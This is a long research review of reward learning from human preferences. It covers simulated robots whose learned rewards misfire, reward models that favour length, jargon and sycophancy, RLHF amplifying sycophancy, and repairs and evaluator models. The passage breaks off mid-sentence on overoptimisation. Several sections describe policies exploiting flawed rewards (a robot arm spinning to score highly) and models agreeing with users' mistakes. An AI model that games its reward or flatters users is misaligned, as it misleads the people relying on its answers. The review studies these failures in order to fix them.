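A neural network that predicts nearly all of an evaluator's choices can still train a policy to pursue the wrong goal. This happens in simulations even when the evaluator never makes a mistake. The problem is harder with language models, because real evaluators may themselves favour flattering or longer responses.

### Robots trained on error-free comparisons

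Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested reward learning on three simulated robots: a two-jointed arm that has to reach a target, a robot that feeds a patient with a spoon, and one that scratches an itch on a patient's arm. For each task, the researchers took a policy that already worked and replaced some of its actions with random ones, in proportions from none to all. They collected 324 runs and compared every possible pair, 52,326 in total. A program labelled the pairs by true reward, without errors, and a small neural network learned a reward from the labels using the Bradley-Terry loss. The researchers then trained a new policy on the learned reward.

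| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The learned reward scored the failing policies above the successful ones, by 277 to 124 in the feeding task. The failing policies were therefore doing well on the reward they were trained to maximize, so weak policy training can't explain these results.

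The feeding robot failed because the network did not account for a change of sign. The network's inputs included the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which is negative on one side of the mouth and positive on the other. In almost every run the spoon approached from the front, so moving it in one direction nearly always helped, and the network learned to reward that direction. But the true reward depends on the distance to the mouth, which grows again once the spoon has passed it. The learned reward therefore rewarded the robot for moving the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it.

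The reaching arm learned to fold up and spin. Faster movement was weakly correlated with higher reward in the data, so the network learned a small positive weight on speed. The policy then spun the arm much faster than it moved anywhere in the data, and at that speed even a small weight produced a large score.

The true reward for reaching depends only on the distance to the target and the force used. When the researchers removed inputs that don't affect this reward, such as joint angles and speeds, performance improved almost linearly with the number removed. Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help the feeding robot, because the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the true reward also needs. A network can learn the wrong function of a relevant input, and removing irrelevant ones won't fix that.

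For the scratching robot, the network failed to learn what makes a good scratch even without irrelevant inputs. A good scratch has to touch the right spot, move far enough from the last point of contact and not press too hard. The inputs contained all the information needed to determine this, but the network didn't learn to combine it. Performance rose sharply once the researchers added an input that recorded whether a scratch had happened.

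More data helped only some of the robots. Feeding success rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326, while scratching success stayed close to zero. A larger network didn't reliably help either. In one test, it came slightly closer to the true reward on behaviour like the training data, but was further from it on the behaviour that policy training produced.

Leaving out a relevant input also hurt performance. In a feeding test, hiding the food from the learned reward network reduced success from 97% to 4%. The robot still brought the spoon to the mouth, but it spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so only the reward network needed this information.

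Tien and colleagues also simulated an evaluator who chose by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, as the Bradley-Terry loss assumes. This evaluator mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs. The learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons stayed high, but the policies did much worse. A correct model of the evaluator's errors therefore does not by itself prevent this kind of failure.

### The same ambiguity in an explicit model

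In the main experiment, the labels always followed the true reward. The failures came from the limited range of behaviour in the data and from the rewards the network tended to learn. An explicit likelihood model using the same inputs would have been subject to the same ambiguity.

Let d be the spoon's position in centimetres, with 0 at the mouth, negative numbers in front of it and positive numbers behind. One candidate reward is −|d|, which is the true one, and the other is d, which rewards moving in one direction forever. The two are equal everywhere in front of the mouth, so if they start with equal prior probability and all the runs stay there, they remain equally probable, as accuracy and length did.

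The posterior captures the ambiguity, but the robot's behaviour depends on how it uses the posterior. Behind the mouth, the candidate rewards are −d and d, which average to 0, the same as at the mouth. A robot that maximises the average reward therefore has no reason to stop at the mouth, while one that maximises the lower of the two rewards does stop there. Asking the evaluator to compare a spoon at the mouth with one behind it would also help tell the candidates apart.

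The explicit model also needs the right candidate rewards. Many such models, including the driving model in Swamy and colleagues' experiment, score behaviour with a weighted sum of features. No weight on the signed position gives a reward that peaks at the mouth, so the modeller would have to include distance from the mouth as a feature. The researchers gave the scratching robot's network the same kind of help when they added an input for successful scratches.

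### Isolating features in language-model answers

The true reward of a chat answer is unknown, so researchers compare reward models' choices with people's. A simple correlation between length and reward can mislead, because longer answers may also contain more useful information. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by rewriting answers to change one feature at a time: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user too readily) or vagueness.

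To test jargon, for example, the researchers had a language model rewrite an answer to add technical terms, then rewrite the result to remove them. Because rewriting can change an answer in other ways, they compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. They made 100 such pairs for each feature and took a majority vote of three people on each pair. They then tested four reward models, all trained on the same public preference dataset.

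The reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people. They chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. The reward models and people differed less on structure. The reward models chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about as often.

A model and a person can each pick the flattering answer half the time but on different questions, so Bharadwaj and colleagues also counted how often the model and the human majority disagreed on a pair. The average was 39.4% across the five features. For jargon it was over 50%. Two unrelated sets of choices with the rates above would disagree on about 49% of pairs, so the reward models matched people's choices on jargon no better than chance. Some of the disagreement reflects differences among people, whose agreement with one another ranged from 72%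 to 86% depending on the feature.

Language models used directly as judges had a stronger bias towards sycophancy. They chose the sycophantic version about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

The training data contained weaker versions of some of these biases. When only one of two answers had a list-like structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. In ordinary answers, jargon may often come with real expertise, so a network can learn to reward the jargon itself, much as in the earlier example where accurate answers were always the longer ones. But the people in the experiment weren't the original annotators, and isolating a feature may have made it more noticeable, so training alone doesn't explain the gap between the two sets of human choices. The study also didn't train a policy on these scores,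 so it doesn't show how far a policy would exploit them.

### When training strengthens sycophancy

A bias in the reward becomes a bias in the policy only under certain conditions, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* works out for prompts where the user holds a false belief. Suppose the starting model agrees with the user in a share p of its answers and corrects the user in the rest. Training with a KL coefficient of τ changes that share by

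p · (1 − p) · (M_agree − M_correct) / Z

M_agree is the average of exp(r/τ) over the starting model's agreeing answers, M_correct is the same average over its correcting answers, and Z is the average over all its answers. Agreement becomes more common exactly when M_agree is larger than M_correct.

When τ is large, training changes the policy only a little, and whether agreement rises or falls depends on which kind of answer has the higher average score. When τ is small, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. For example, suppose the starting model agrees 20% of the time and every correcting answer scores 0.5. Of the agreeing answers, 99% score 0 and 1% score 3, for an average of 0.03. With τ at 1, training reduces agreement from 20% to 15%. With τ at 0.2, it raises agreement to 99.9%. A developer who tested the reward model under light training would see sycophancy fall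 and might not expect it to rise under stronger training.

If annotators' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the average score gap between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log odds that annotators prefer the agreeing answer. Rare but strong preferences count heavily in this average. For example, if annotators pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average log odds are about −0.09. Correcting answers then score slightly higher on average, even though annotators lean towards agreement in most pairs.

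To measure how often reward models favor agreement with a user's mistake, the researchers added pressure from the user to factual questions, such as a wrong suggestion or a challenge to the model's reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that accepted the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts.

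The researchers then used best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, to test whether this gap predicts behaviour. Sycophancy increased with N on prompts where agreement scored higher and decreased on the others. The prediction held even though they had measured the gap on answers from a different model.

The paper concludes that sycophancy comes from people's preferences and isn't a failure of reward modelling. In the robot experiments, by contrast, the labels were right but the learned reward was still wrong. A separate term for the evaluator's errors had nothing to correct in that data, but it might help with sycophancy if annotators pick flattering answers they wouldn't endorse on reflection. As with the length term discussed earlier, though, ordinary comparisons can't show how much of the preference for agreement is an error.

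### Repairs to the data and the network

Adding training pairs in which a spurious feature appears in the worse answer can weaken that feature's effect on the reward. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a certain feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, kept the original preference, and trained the reward models on these new pairs. The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no loss on a general test of reward models.

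Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by about 23 percentage points, and jargon, where it fell by about 17. Disagreement fell by 3 points for length and rose by 4 or 5 for structure and sycophancy, but these three changes could be due to chance. The new pairs always put the feature in the losing answer, so they train the network to penalise it, although the aim is usually for the network to ignore it. This can overcorrect if the network didn't already favour the feature too much, as with structure and sycophancy.

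Someone also has to identify the feature before making such pairs. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) avoids this by using the reward model to guide a search for answers it scores wrongly, then adding those answers to its training data.

Other repairs change the network. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split the network's internal summary of an answer into two parts, called causal and non-causal, and compute the score from the causal part alone. A second scorer is trained to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, while the network is trained to make that scorer fail. To keep the network from discarding information, the two parts together must still contain enough to reconstruct the original summary.

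An experiment tested the method by planting a spurious feature. In the training data, the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" came before 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones, so when only one answer in a pair had the phrase, it was the preferred one 94% of the time. In the test data, 30% of both kinds of answer had the phrase, so it no longer predicted which answer was preferred. On test data of the same type as the training data, a standard reward model was 11.4 percentage points less accurate than a version trained without the phrase. The split model was only 1.7 points less accurate.

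The method also improved the policies. In mathematics, where the researchers could check the final answers, policies trained with the split model averaged 74.0% on the main tests, compared with 67.8% for those trained with a standard reward model.

Training can't guarantee that the "causal" part contains only features that cause people's choices. It pushes whatever predicts those choices into that part, and the planted phrase predicted them well. Yang and colleagues also limit how much information the causal part can hold, which may be why the phrase had less influence. But the method learns from the same comparisons as an ordinary reward model, so it can't separate features that always occur together.

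### Subtracting a named feature

The most direct repair is to subtract the unwanted feature from the score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making it more common:

λ = τ · ln(M_agree / M_correct)

if this is positive, and zero otherwise. In the earlier example with τ at 0.2, subtracting 1.58 from every agreeing answer brings the agreement rate back from 99.9% to 20%. The penalty requires a detector that can reliably tell agreement from correction during training, and the paper leaves a practical test of this to later work.

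An explicit likelihood model with a length term makes a similar correction, so any side effects of subtracting a feature are relevant to explicit models too.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found serious side effects when they penalised length. They trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, against a public reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token (a word or piece of a word). They ran each setting with four random seeds. The table compares the results with no penalty and with the strongest penalty.

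| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers, but the model became more confident while getting more trivia questions wrong. Its stated confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so that test alone would not have revealed these problems. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, which shows that the penalty caused the change.

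Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They argue that removing one feature from the reward leaves the policy with the same incentive to exploit the others. A length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models tend to score confident answers highly, so the policy becomes more confident. This explanation fits the results, but accuracy could have fallen for another reason, such as shorter answers leaving less room to work out the facts.

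The researchers also tested two published corrections on five reward models. One, by Huang and colleagues, estimates how scores change with length and subtracts the trend. On a set of general instructions, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when the researchers pooled answers to all prompts. Within individual prompts, however, four of the reward models now favoured shorter answers, and three of those did so more strongly than they had favoured longer ones before. Bias within prompts matters because a policy chooses among answers to the same prompt. With best-of-N sampling, the correction lowered one reward model's accuracy on school mathematics problems by 3.6 percentage points, but improved some others' results on general instructions.

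### Why a fixed test set can't certify a repair

Developers often check a repaired reward model on a fixed set of answers. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Auditor* that a model can do well on a clean test set and then falter when prompts contain typos or answers come in another format. Lamparth and colleagues go further and prove that no measurement on a fixed set can distinguish a successful repair from a harmful one, even if the measurement includes the true quality of every answer.

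The proof changes only the starting model and holds the test set, the reward model, the repair and the true reward fixed. Every measurement on the test set is therefore identical, but the trained policies have four different outcomes, because the effect of a repair depends on how features co-occur in the starting model's own answers.

The proof uses normally distributed features, for which the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the learned score is accuracy plus length, only accuracy has real value, and the repair removes length from the score. With a KL coefficient of τ, the repair changes the trained policy's average for any feature by

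−Cov(feature, length) / τ

where Cov is the covariance in the starting model's answers. It is positive if the feature tends to increase with length and negative if it tends to decrease. The table shows four possible starting models, with τ at 1.

| Cov(accuracy, length) | Cov(confidence, length) | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | 0 |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
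| +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |

The repair works without side effects only for the first model. With the second, it improves accuracy but also makes the policy more confident. The third shows the same pattern as the length-penalty experiment, and would explain that result if the starting model's longer answers were both more accurate and more cautious. With the fourth, the repair removes something useful without creating a new bias.

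A test set written by other models contains no information about these covariances. Sampling answers from the starting model would reveal them, but could still miss rare answers that strong training makes common.

The remedy is to train a policy on the repaired reward, or use best-of-N sampling, and measure the resulting answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two different starting models, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. They prove that these measurements are enough to tell the four outcomes apart. This follows almost directly from their definitions, since each outcome depends on whether true quality rose or fell and whether another spurious feature changed. The hard part is measuring true quality and knowing which features to track, because a bias that nobody measures can still grow.

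The researchers reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning and found that none reported enough evidence to show that a repair had worked without creating another problem. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, counting the researchers' own tests of two of the methods. Another 12 showed that the trained policy improved but didn't report what happened to the other spurious features. The remaining 13 didn't measure the policy's true quality. These gaps leave open the possibility that the repairs failed.

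The theorem applies to any method that produces a single score, whether or not a neural network computes it. A modeller who infers a posterior, removes the estimated effect of length and trains a policy on the average reward needs to run the same checks on the policy's answers.

### Experiments with uncertain reward networks

None of these studies fits an explicit likelihood model to the same comparisons as the reward network, so they can't show which approach would learn fewer spurious features. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) comes closest, comparing an ordinary reward network with a Bayesian one. The Bayesian version has a probability distribution over its weights, and so over possible rewards, but it still uses the usual formula for the evaluator's choices.

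The experiments used six small grid worlds with misleading features. In one, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In successful runs the agent stops at the goal, so still water predicts success, and a reward network may learn to reward still water anywhere.

Chen and colleagues' method uses the Bayesian network's uncertainty to choose which run to ask about next. The evaluator's answers place that run in a ranking of all the runs so far, and each placement implies many further comparisons. In a version of the task with lava to avoid, the average return was 17.7, compared with 8.7 for ordinary training with the same number of questions. The ordinary method's results varied widely across five random seeds, because the network sometimes learned the right goal and sometimes the misleading one. The new method had the higher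 average on five of the six tasks, although Chen and colleagues say the statistical evidence is not particularly strong. All the methods did badly on the sixth task, which involved finding the right door.

The improvement may not come from the posterior, because the method also changes which questions the evaluator answers and how many comparisons each answer provides. A similar method that chose individual pairs by their expected information, without building a ranking, often did no better than ordinary training. The simulated evaluators also made few errors, and the researchers warn that a ranking built from noisy answers could be less reliable.

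## Experiments that give language-model reward models a model of the evaluator

Ordinary reward-model training assumes an evaluator whose β is 1 in every comparison. Researchers can change this assumption while keeping the neural network and data the same, so any change in the results comes from the assumed evaluator. In experiments with language models, they have varied β from one comparison to the next, estimated it from facts about the annotator, allowed for unrecorded differences between annotators, and assumed that people judge decisions as well as outcomes.

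### A separate β for each comparison

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, lower β when an evaluator's choice looks like the result of a cognitive bias. In a well-known psychology experiment on one such bias, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most then say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

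A language model acts as the judge. It gives each choice a bias score from 0 to 1, which estimates the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. In the main experiment,

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−30 · (0.4 − bias score)))

so β drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the score passes 0.4. The reward model then trains on the usual loss with this β multiplying the score gap. Each comparison therefore pushes on the gap with a strength of β · (1 − P) instead of the usual 1 − P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the evaluator's choice.

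| Bias score | β | Push if the two scores are equal | Push if the chosen answer scores 2 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.047 | 0.024 | 0.025 |

A label with a bias score of 0.5 therefore has about a twentieth of its usual effect when the network's scores are equal, and about a thirty-fifth when they already contradict the label.

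The test questions were multiple-choice puzzles designed to trigger known biases. Horter and colleagues reduced each one to an unbiased answer and a biased answer. They simulated the evaluators by giving each question three labels that favoured the biased answer and one that favoured the unbiased answer. They then trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a policy, starting both from the language model Mistral-7B and varying only β between runs.

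On 2,900 test questions, the policy trained with varying β picked the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for the policy trained with β fixed at 1 and 42.4% for the model before this training. Other fixed values of β, and random ones, did about as badly as 1. On a smaller dataset with 21 test questions, the new method scored 49.2% and the baselines about 10%. The method didn't significantly change the policy's score on a general test of truthfulness.

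### What the judge contributes

The fixed values failed because no positive β can reverse the majority on a pair if it applies equally to both choices. When three in four labels favour the biased answer and β is 1, the best fit scores the unbiased answer 1.10 lower, and any other fixed β only rescales that gap. Horter and colleagues' β can reverse the majority because it depends on which answer the evaluator picked. If it is 0.95 for the unbiased choice and 0.047 for the biased one, the best fit to the same labels scores the unbiased answer 2.57 higher.

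The method discounts suspect labels, but its formula is then no longer a probability model of the evaluator. At a gap of 2.57, it gives her a 92% chance of picking the unbiased answer and a 47% chance of picking the biased one, which add up to 139%.

Horter and colleagues also tried a β that depended only on the question, which does give a valid probability model. On the smaller dataset, the resulting policy picked the unbiased answer 9.4% of the time, compared with 9.9% when β was fixed at 1. When β depended only on the chosen answer's bias score, the rate was 54.6%. The gain came from the judge's opinion of which answer was biased, so the experiment is weaker evidence for modelling evaluators than it appears from the headline numbers. The baselines all used fixed or random values of β, and none was trained on the judge's verdicts alone, which would have shown how much the human labels added.

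The judge for the larger dataset was Mistral-7B-Instruct, which is closely related to the model being trained. For some types of bias, it tended to pick the wrong answer as the more biased one. The researchers used 20 examples of each type, labelled with the correct answer, to find these types and reverse the judge's scores for them. After this correction, the judge identified the more biased answer in 82.2% of pairs.

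Results depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 of 29 bias types where the judge was right in more than 85% of pairs, the policy gained more than 80 percentage points over the baseline. For the four types where it was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues note that performance didn't get worse with these poor judges, but the baseline averaged 1.8%, so it could hardly have fallen. They also added random noise to the bias scores and found that the changes in β still did more good than harm when the judge's accuracy fell to 57%. However, that test recalculated β without training new policies, and random noise is a milder error than consistently mistaking one kind of reasonable choice for a bias, which would push the reward in the wrong direction every time.

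In Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewriting experiments, language-model judges favoured sycophantic answers far more than people did. A judge with this preference might lower β for the people who rejected flattery.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but defend the method by arguing that it overrides people only where long-running psychological experiments have found them less rational. This defense works for the Linda problem, which has a right answer. It is harder to apply when someone prefers a confident reply to a hedged one, because the tone may have misled her or she may simply want a direct answer.

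### Estimating reliability from the annotator's profile

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, do without a judge and estimate β from the comparisons themselves. Their data come from PRISM, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers by language models and also described themselves. If f₁, f₂ and so on are facts about an annotator, such as her age group or how familiar she is with language models, the method sets

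β = f₁ + w₂ · f₂ + w₃ · f₃ + …

and puts this β into the Bradley-Terry formula. The language model that supplies the features of each answer stays frozen. Training alternates between small updates to the weights w and small updates to the reward, which is a weighted sum of 2,048 features.

f₁ appears without a weight because its weight is fixed at 1. Comparisons determine only the product of β and the reward, so the modeller has to assume a scale and a sign for the reward, and fixing this weight sets both.

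The model also assumes that everyone shares one reward. Suppose 80% of annotators pick the longer of two answers 80% of the time, and the other 20% prefer short answers and pick the longer one only 40% of the time. With the majority's β set to 1, the best fit gives the longer answer a reward 1.39 higher than the shorter one, compared with 0.94 under ordinary pooling, and gives the minority a β of −0.29. Because that β is negative, the model treats each minority choice of a short answer as mild evidence that long answers are better.

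This makes the estimates from PRISM hard to interpret. Being aged 55 to 64 adds 0.283 to an annotator's β, being somewhat familiar with language models adds 0.203, and never having married adds 0.130. Being unsure whether one has directly used a language model subtracts 0.079. The confidence intervals all exclude zero, and Liu and colleagues interpret the effects as differences in rationality. But people who have never married, for example, may have a higher β because their tastes are closer to the shared reward.

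The method also produces a confidence interval for each reward. The interval is wider than it would be if β were treated as known, because the uncertainty in the weights w carries over to the reward. In simulations with 600 comparisons drawn from the assumed model, the 95% intervals contained the true reward about 95% of the time.

On real answers, the intervals were often too wide to separate good from bad. Two film reviews scored 0.494 and 0.472, with an interval for the difference from −1.138 to 1.183, so the method treated them as a tie. The lower-scoring review described Will Smith as playing James Cameron, just after naming Cameron as the film's producer. When a user asked for a Bloody Mary recipe, a recipe for a tequila variation clearly beat an answer that drifted into messages about a custom order, with an interval for the difference from 0.384 to 2.708. As in the earlier length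 example, the intervals account only for sampling noise, not for errors caused by frozen features that miss what matters or by a wrong model of the annotator.

Liu and colleagues used best-of-N sampling rather than training a policy. They chose among up to 128 answers to each of 805 prompts and scored the chosen answers with a separate reward model. Choosing by the lower end of the interval beat choosing by the point estimate for all five values of N, by 0.7% to 2.2%. Across three other versions of best-of-N, it did better in 12 of 15 comparisons. Both selection rules used the same fitted reward, so this comparison tests whether caution helps and can't show whether estimating β improved the reward.

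### Hidden differences and the Borda count

Preference datasets often don't record the differences that affect evaluators' choices. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an evaluator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the evaluator's identity, mood, or instructions.

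They prove that, when every pair comes up equally often and each answer can have any score, the standard loss ranks answers by their average chance of beating the others. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks below it. The reason is that, at the best fit, each answer's predicted wins match its actual wins:

Σ P_model(A over B) = Σ P_data(A over B)

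where both sums run over every other answer B. (A small penalty on large scores, which the proof includes, keeps the scores finite and doesn't change the ranking.) An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it must also have more actual ones. The earlier example from Xing, in which a total of wins overrode a majority, is a case of the same rule.

The Borda count does not reflect how strongly each person prefers an option. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot that could mention the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 20 points to the 20% of users who need it and −1 to the other 80%, who find it annoying. Its average value is 3.2, but it loses 80% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to favour responses without it. If the information were worth only 2 points to those who need it,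 the average would be −0.4, and leaving it out would be right. The comparisons would be the same in both cases, so no method can always recover average utility from pooled comparisons.

The standard loss ranks answers by average utility if the hidden differences act like identical random noise on every answer, but problems arise when they affect some answers much more than others. The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. An annotator who wants answer A to win and sees B as its main rival can help A by choosing a poor answer, C, over B.

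### Conflicting labels for helpfulness and harmlessness

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is for the reward model to output a distribution of utilities for each answer. In one version, this is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of utility levels. Neither is a posterior in the sense used so far. The spread represents disagreement among evaluators, and it remains however many comparisons there are.

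The researchers tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic in which half the labels mark the more helpful answer and half mark the less harmful one. The reward model's input doesn't include which criterion the annotator used. They then gave the model pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often it scored the harmful answer above the safe one.

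| Labels | Reward model and score used | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | Standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Normal distribution, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both | Normal distribution, lowest 1% | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both | Utility levels, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
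| Both | Utility levels, lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Changing the likelihood alone made results slightly worse. The improvement came from scoring each answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution. For example, a harmful answer with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 scores −2.7, while a refusal with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores −0.2. The refusal ranks higher despite its lower mean because evaluators disagree about it less.

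The distributions also showed that the labels were mixed. The answers explained 0.89 of the variation in utility for helpfulness labels and 0.77 for harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 for the two combined. In the version with utility levels, the share also fell, from 0.63 and 0.53 to 0.41. The two versions give quite different values for the same data, so the measure is more useful for comparing datasets than as an absolute figure.

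Siththaranjan and colleagues scored only the reward model and didn't train a policy on it. A policy trained against the cautious score might find harmful answers for which the network wrongly predicts a narrow spread. Caution also isn't always the right response to disagreement. If the grant information is worth −1 to most students and 20 to a few, and other content is worth 0 to everyone, scoring by the bottom 1% favours leaving the grant information out. The cautious rule suited the jailbreak test because the designers wanted one group of labels to work as a veto.

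### Judging decisions as well as outcomes

In all these models, the evaluator compares how good two results are. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) argues that people also judge whether the decisions were good. This matters most when the evaluator sees a short clip of a longer task, as in Christiano and colleagues' work on robots and Atari games.

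The usual model adds up the reward within each clip. Knox and colleagues use regret instead, which is how much the clip falls short of the best possible play. If V is the best total reward obtainable from a given position, and chance plays no part,

regret = V(start) − (reward during the clip + V(end))

The Boltzmann formula then applies to regret, with lower regret preferred.

For example, suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away, so V is −5 at the start. In one two-step clip it moves towards the goal, and in a second it moves away. Both clips have a reward of −2, so the usual model predicts a 50:50 choice. The first clip ends three steps from the goal and has a regret of 0, while the second ends seven steps away and has a regret of 4. With β at 1, the regret model predicts that the evaluator will pick the first clip 98% of the time.

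A worse problem for the usual model in this task is that it predicts the same choices whether the reward is −1 or +1 per step, because the change adds 4 to the total for both clips. But with a reward of +1, the best policy is to avoid the goal and keep collecting points. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always determine the best policies, even if the evaluator never errs, and that comparisons based on reward totals sometimes don't.

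People on Amazon's Mechanical Turk also gave comparisons for a grid task in which an agent makes deliveries and has to avoid sheep. The regret model predicted their choices better than the usual model did, and the rewards inferred with it tended to produce better policies.

The regret model assumes that the evaluator can recognise the best behaviour, which becomes less likely as tasks get harder. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) questions the model's further assumption that people judge a decision by what a perfect agent would do next. They may instead judge it by what they believe this particular agent will do. This belief is about the agent's ability, whereas the belief in Lang and colleagues' work was about events the evaluator couldn't see. Suppose a short path along a cliff is worth 10 and a longer path is worth 8. An evaluator who trusts the agent's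 balance will pick the cliff path. If the agent has a 5% chance of falling, with a penalty of 100, the cliff path is worth only about 5, and the agent learns the more dangerous route from her preference.

### Regret in language-model training

For single complete answers to a prompt, assuming that preferences follow regret gives the same loss as assuming that they follow reward. Both answers start from the same prompt and nothing follows them, so the difference in regret equals the difference in reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) likewise notes that the most common method of fine-tuning language models can be derived from either assumption.

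The two readings differ in a conversation with several turns. Developers usually train the policy to give the highest-scoring reply at each turn, ignoring later turns. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, point out that this makes sense if annotators judge by regret, because a reply's score then already includes its effect on the rest of the conversation and later scores don't need to be added.

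Adding up the scores would be risky. If they were exactly right, the best action in every situation would score 0, the maximum. But learned scores contain errors, and if an error makes going round in a circle score 0.1 per lap, a policy that maximises the total will keep circling. A policy that picks the highest-scoring action at each step may avoid the circle because it ignores scores from future laps.

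Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, apply regret to the separate steps of an answer. Their method, RePO, is a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), so it has no separate reward model. It scores a step as

τ · (log(π(step) / π_ref(step)) − later deviation)

where the later deviation measures how far the model that wrote the answer strays from the best policy in the rest of the text. DPO uses only the first term, which amounts to assuming that the policy in training wrote the answers itself.

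RePO did better than DPO on chat. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 36.6%, compared with 23.9% for DPO. KTO, a method built on the finding that people feel losses more strongly than gains, came much closer, at 34.7%. On Arena-Hard, another chat test, KTO beat RePO by 30.4% to 27.1% with the same model size and by 63.9% to 60.1% with a 4-billion-parameter model.

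Kim and colleagues also cut the ends off correct mathematics solutions and added pairs that marked the cut versions as worse. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 72.6% to 77.7% for DPO but stayed at about 80% for RePO. They take this as a sign that RePO already has this preference built in. In their main results, however, DPO scored 77.3% on the same test without the extra pairs, so much of its apparent gain may be variation between training runs.

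These experiments test trained policies, which most work on evaluator models does not do. They provide little evidence about how people judge, because the chat comparisons were synthetic and the mathematics labels came from checking whether the final answer was correct. The evidence that regret describes human choices still comes mainly from the delivery game.

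## Experiments on whether reward models know what they do not know

Most of the reward models described so far give each answer a single score. A policy in training responds to a score of 3 in the same way whether thousands of similar comparisons support it or none do. If the reward model also indicated how well the data support each score, the policy could avoid answers whose high scores have little support. Researchers have tried this with full posteriors in small problems and with approximations that need less compute in language models.

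### Overoptimisation curves

By 2022 developers had often seen policies overoptimise, but measuring the effect carefully takes more human judgements than they could afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human evaluator with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained other reward models on these labels, optimised answers against them, and treated the gold model's scores as the truth.

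Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting point. The gold score rose and then fell, following

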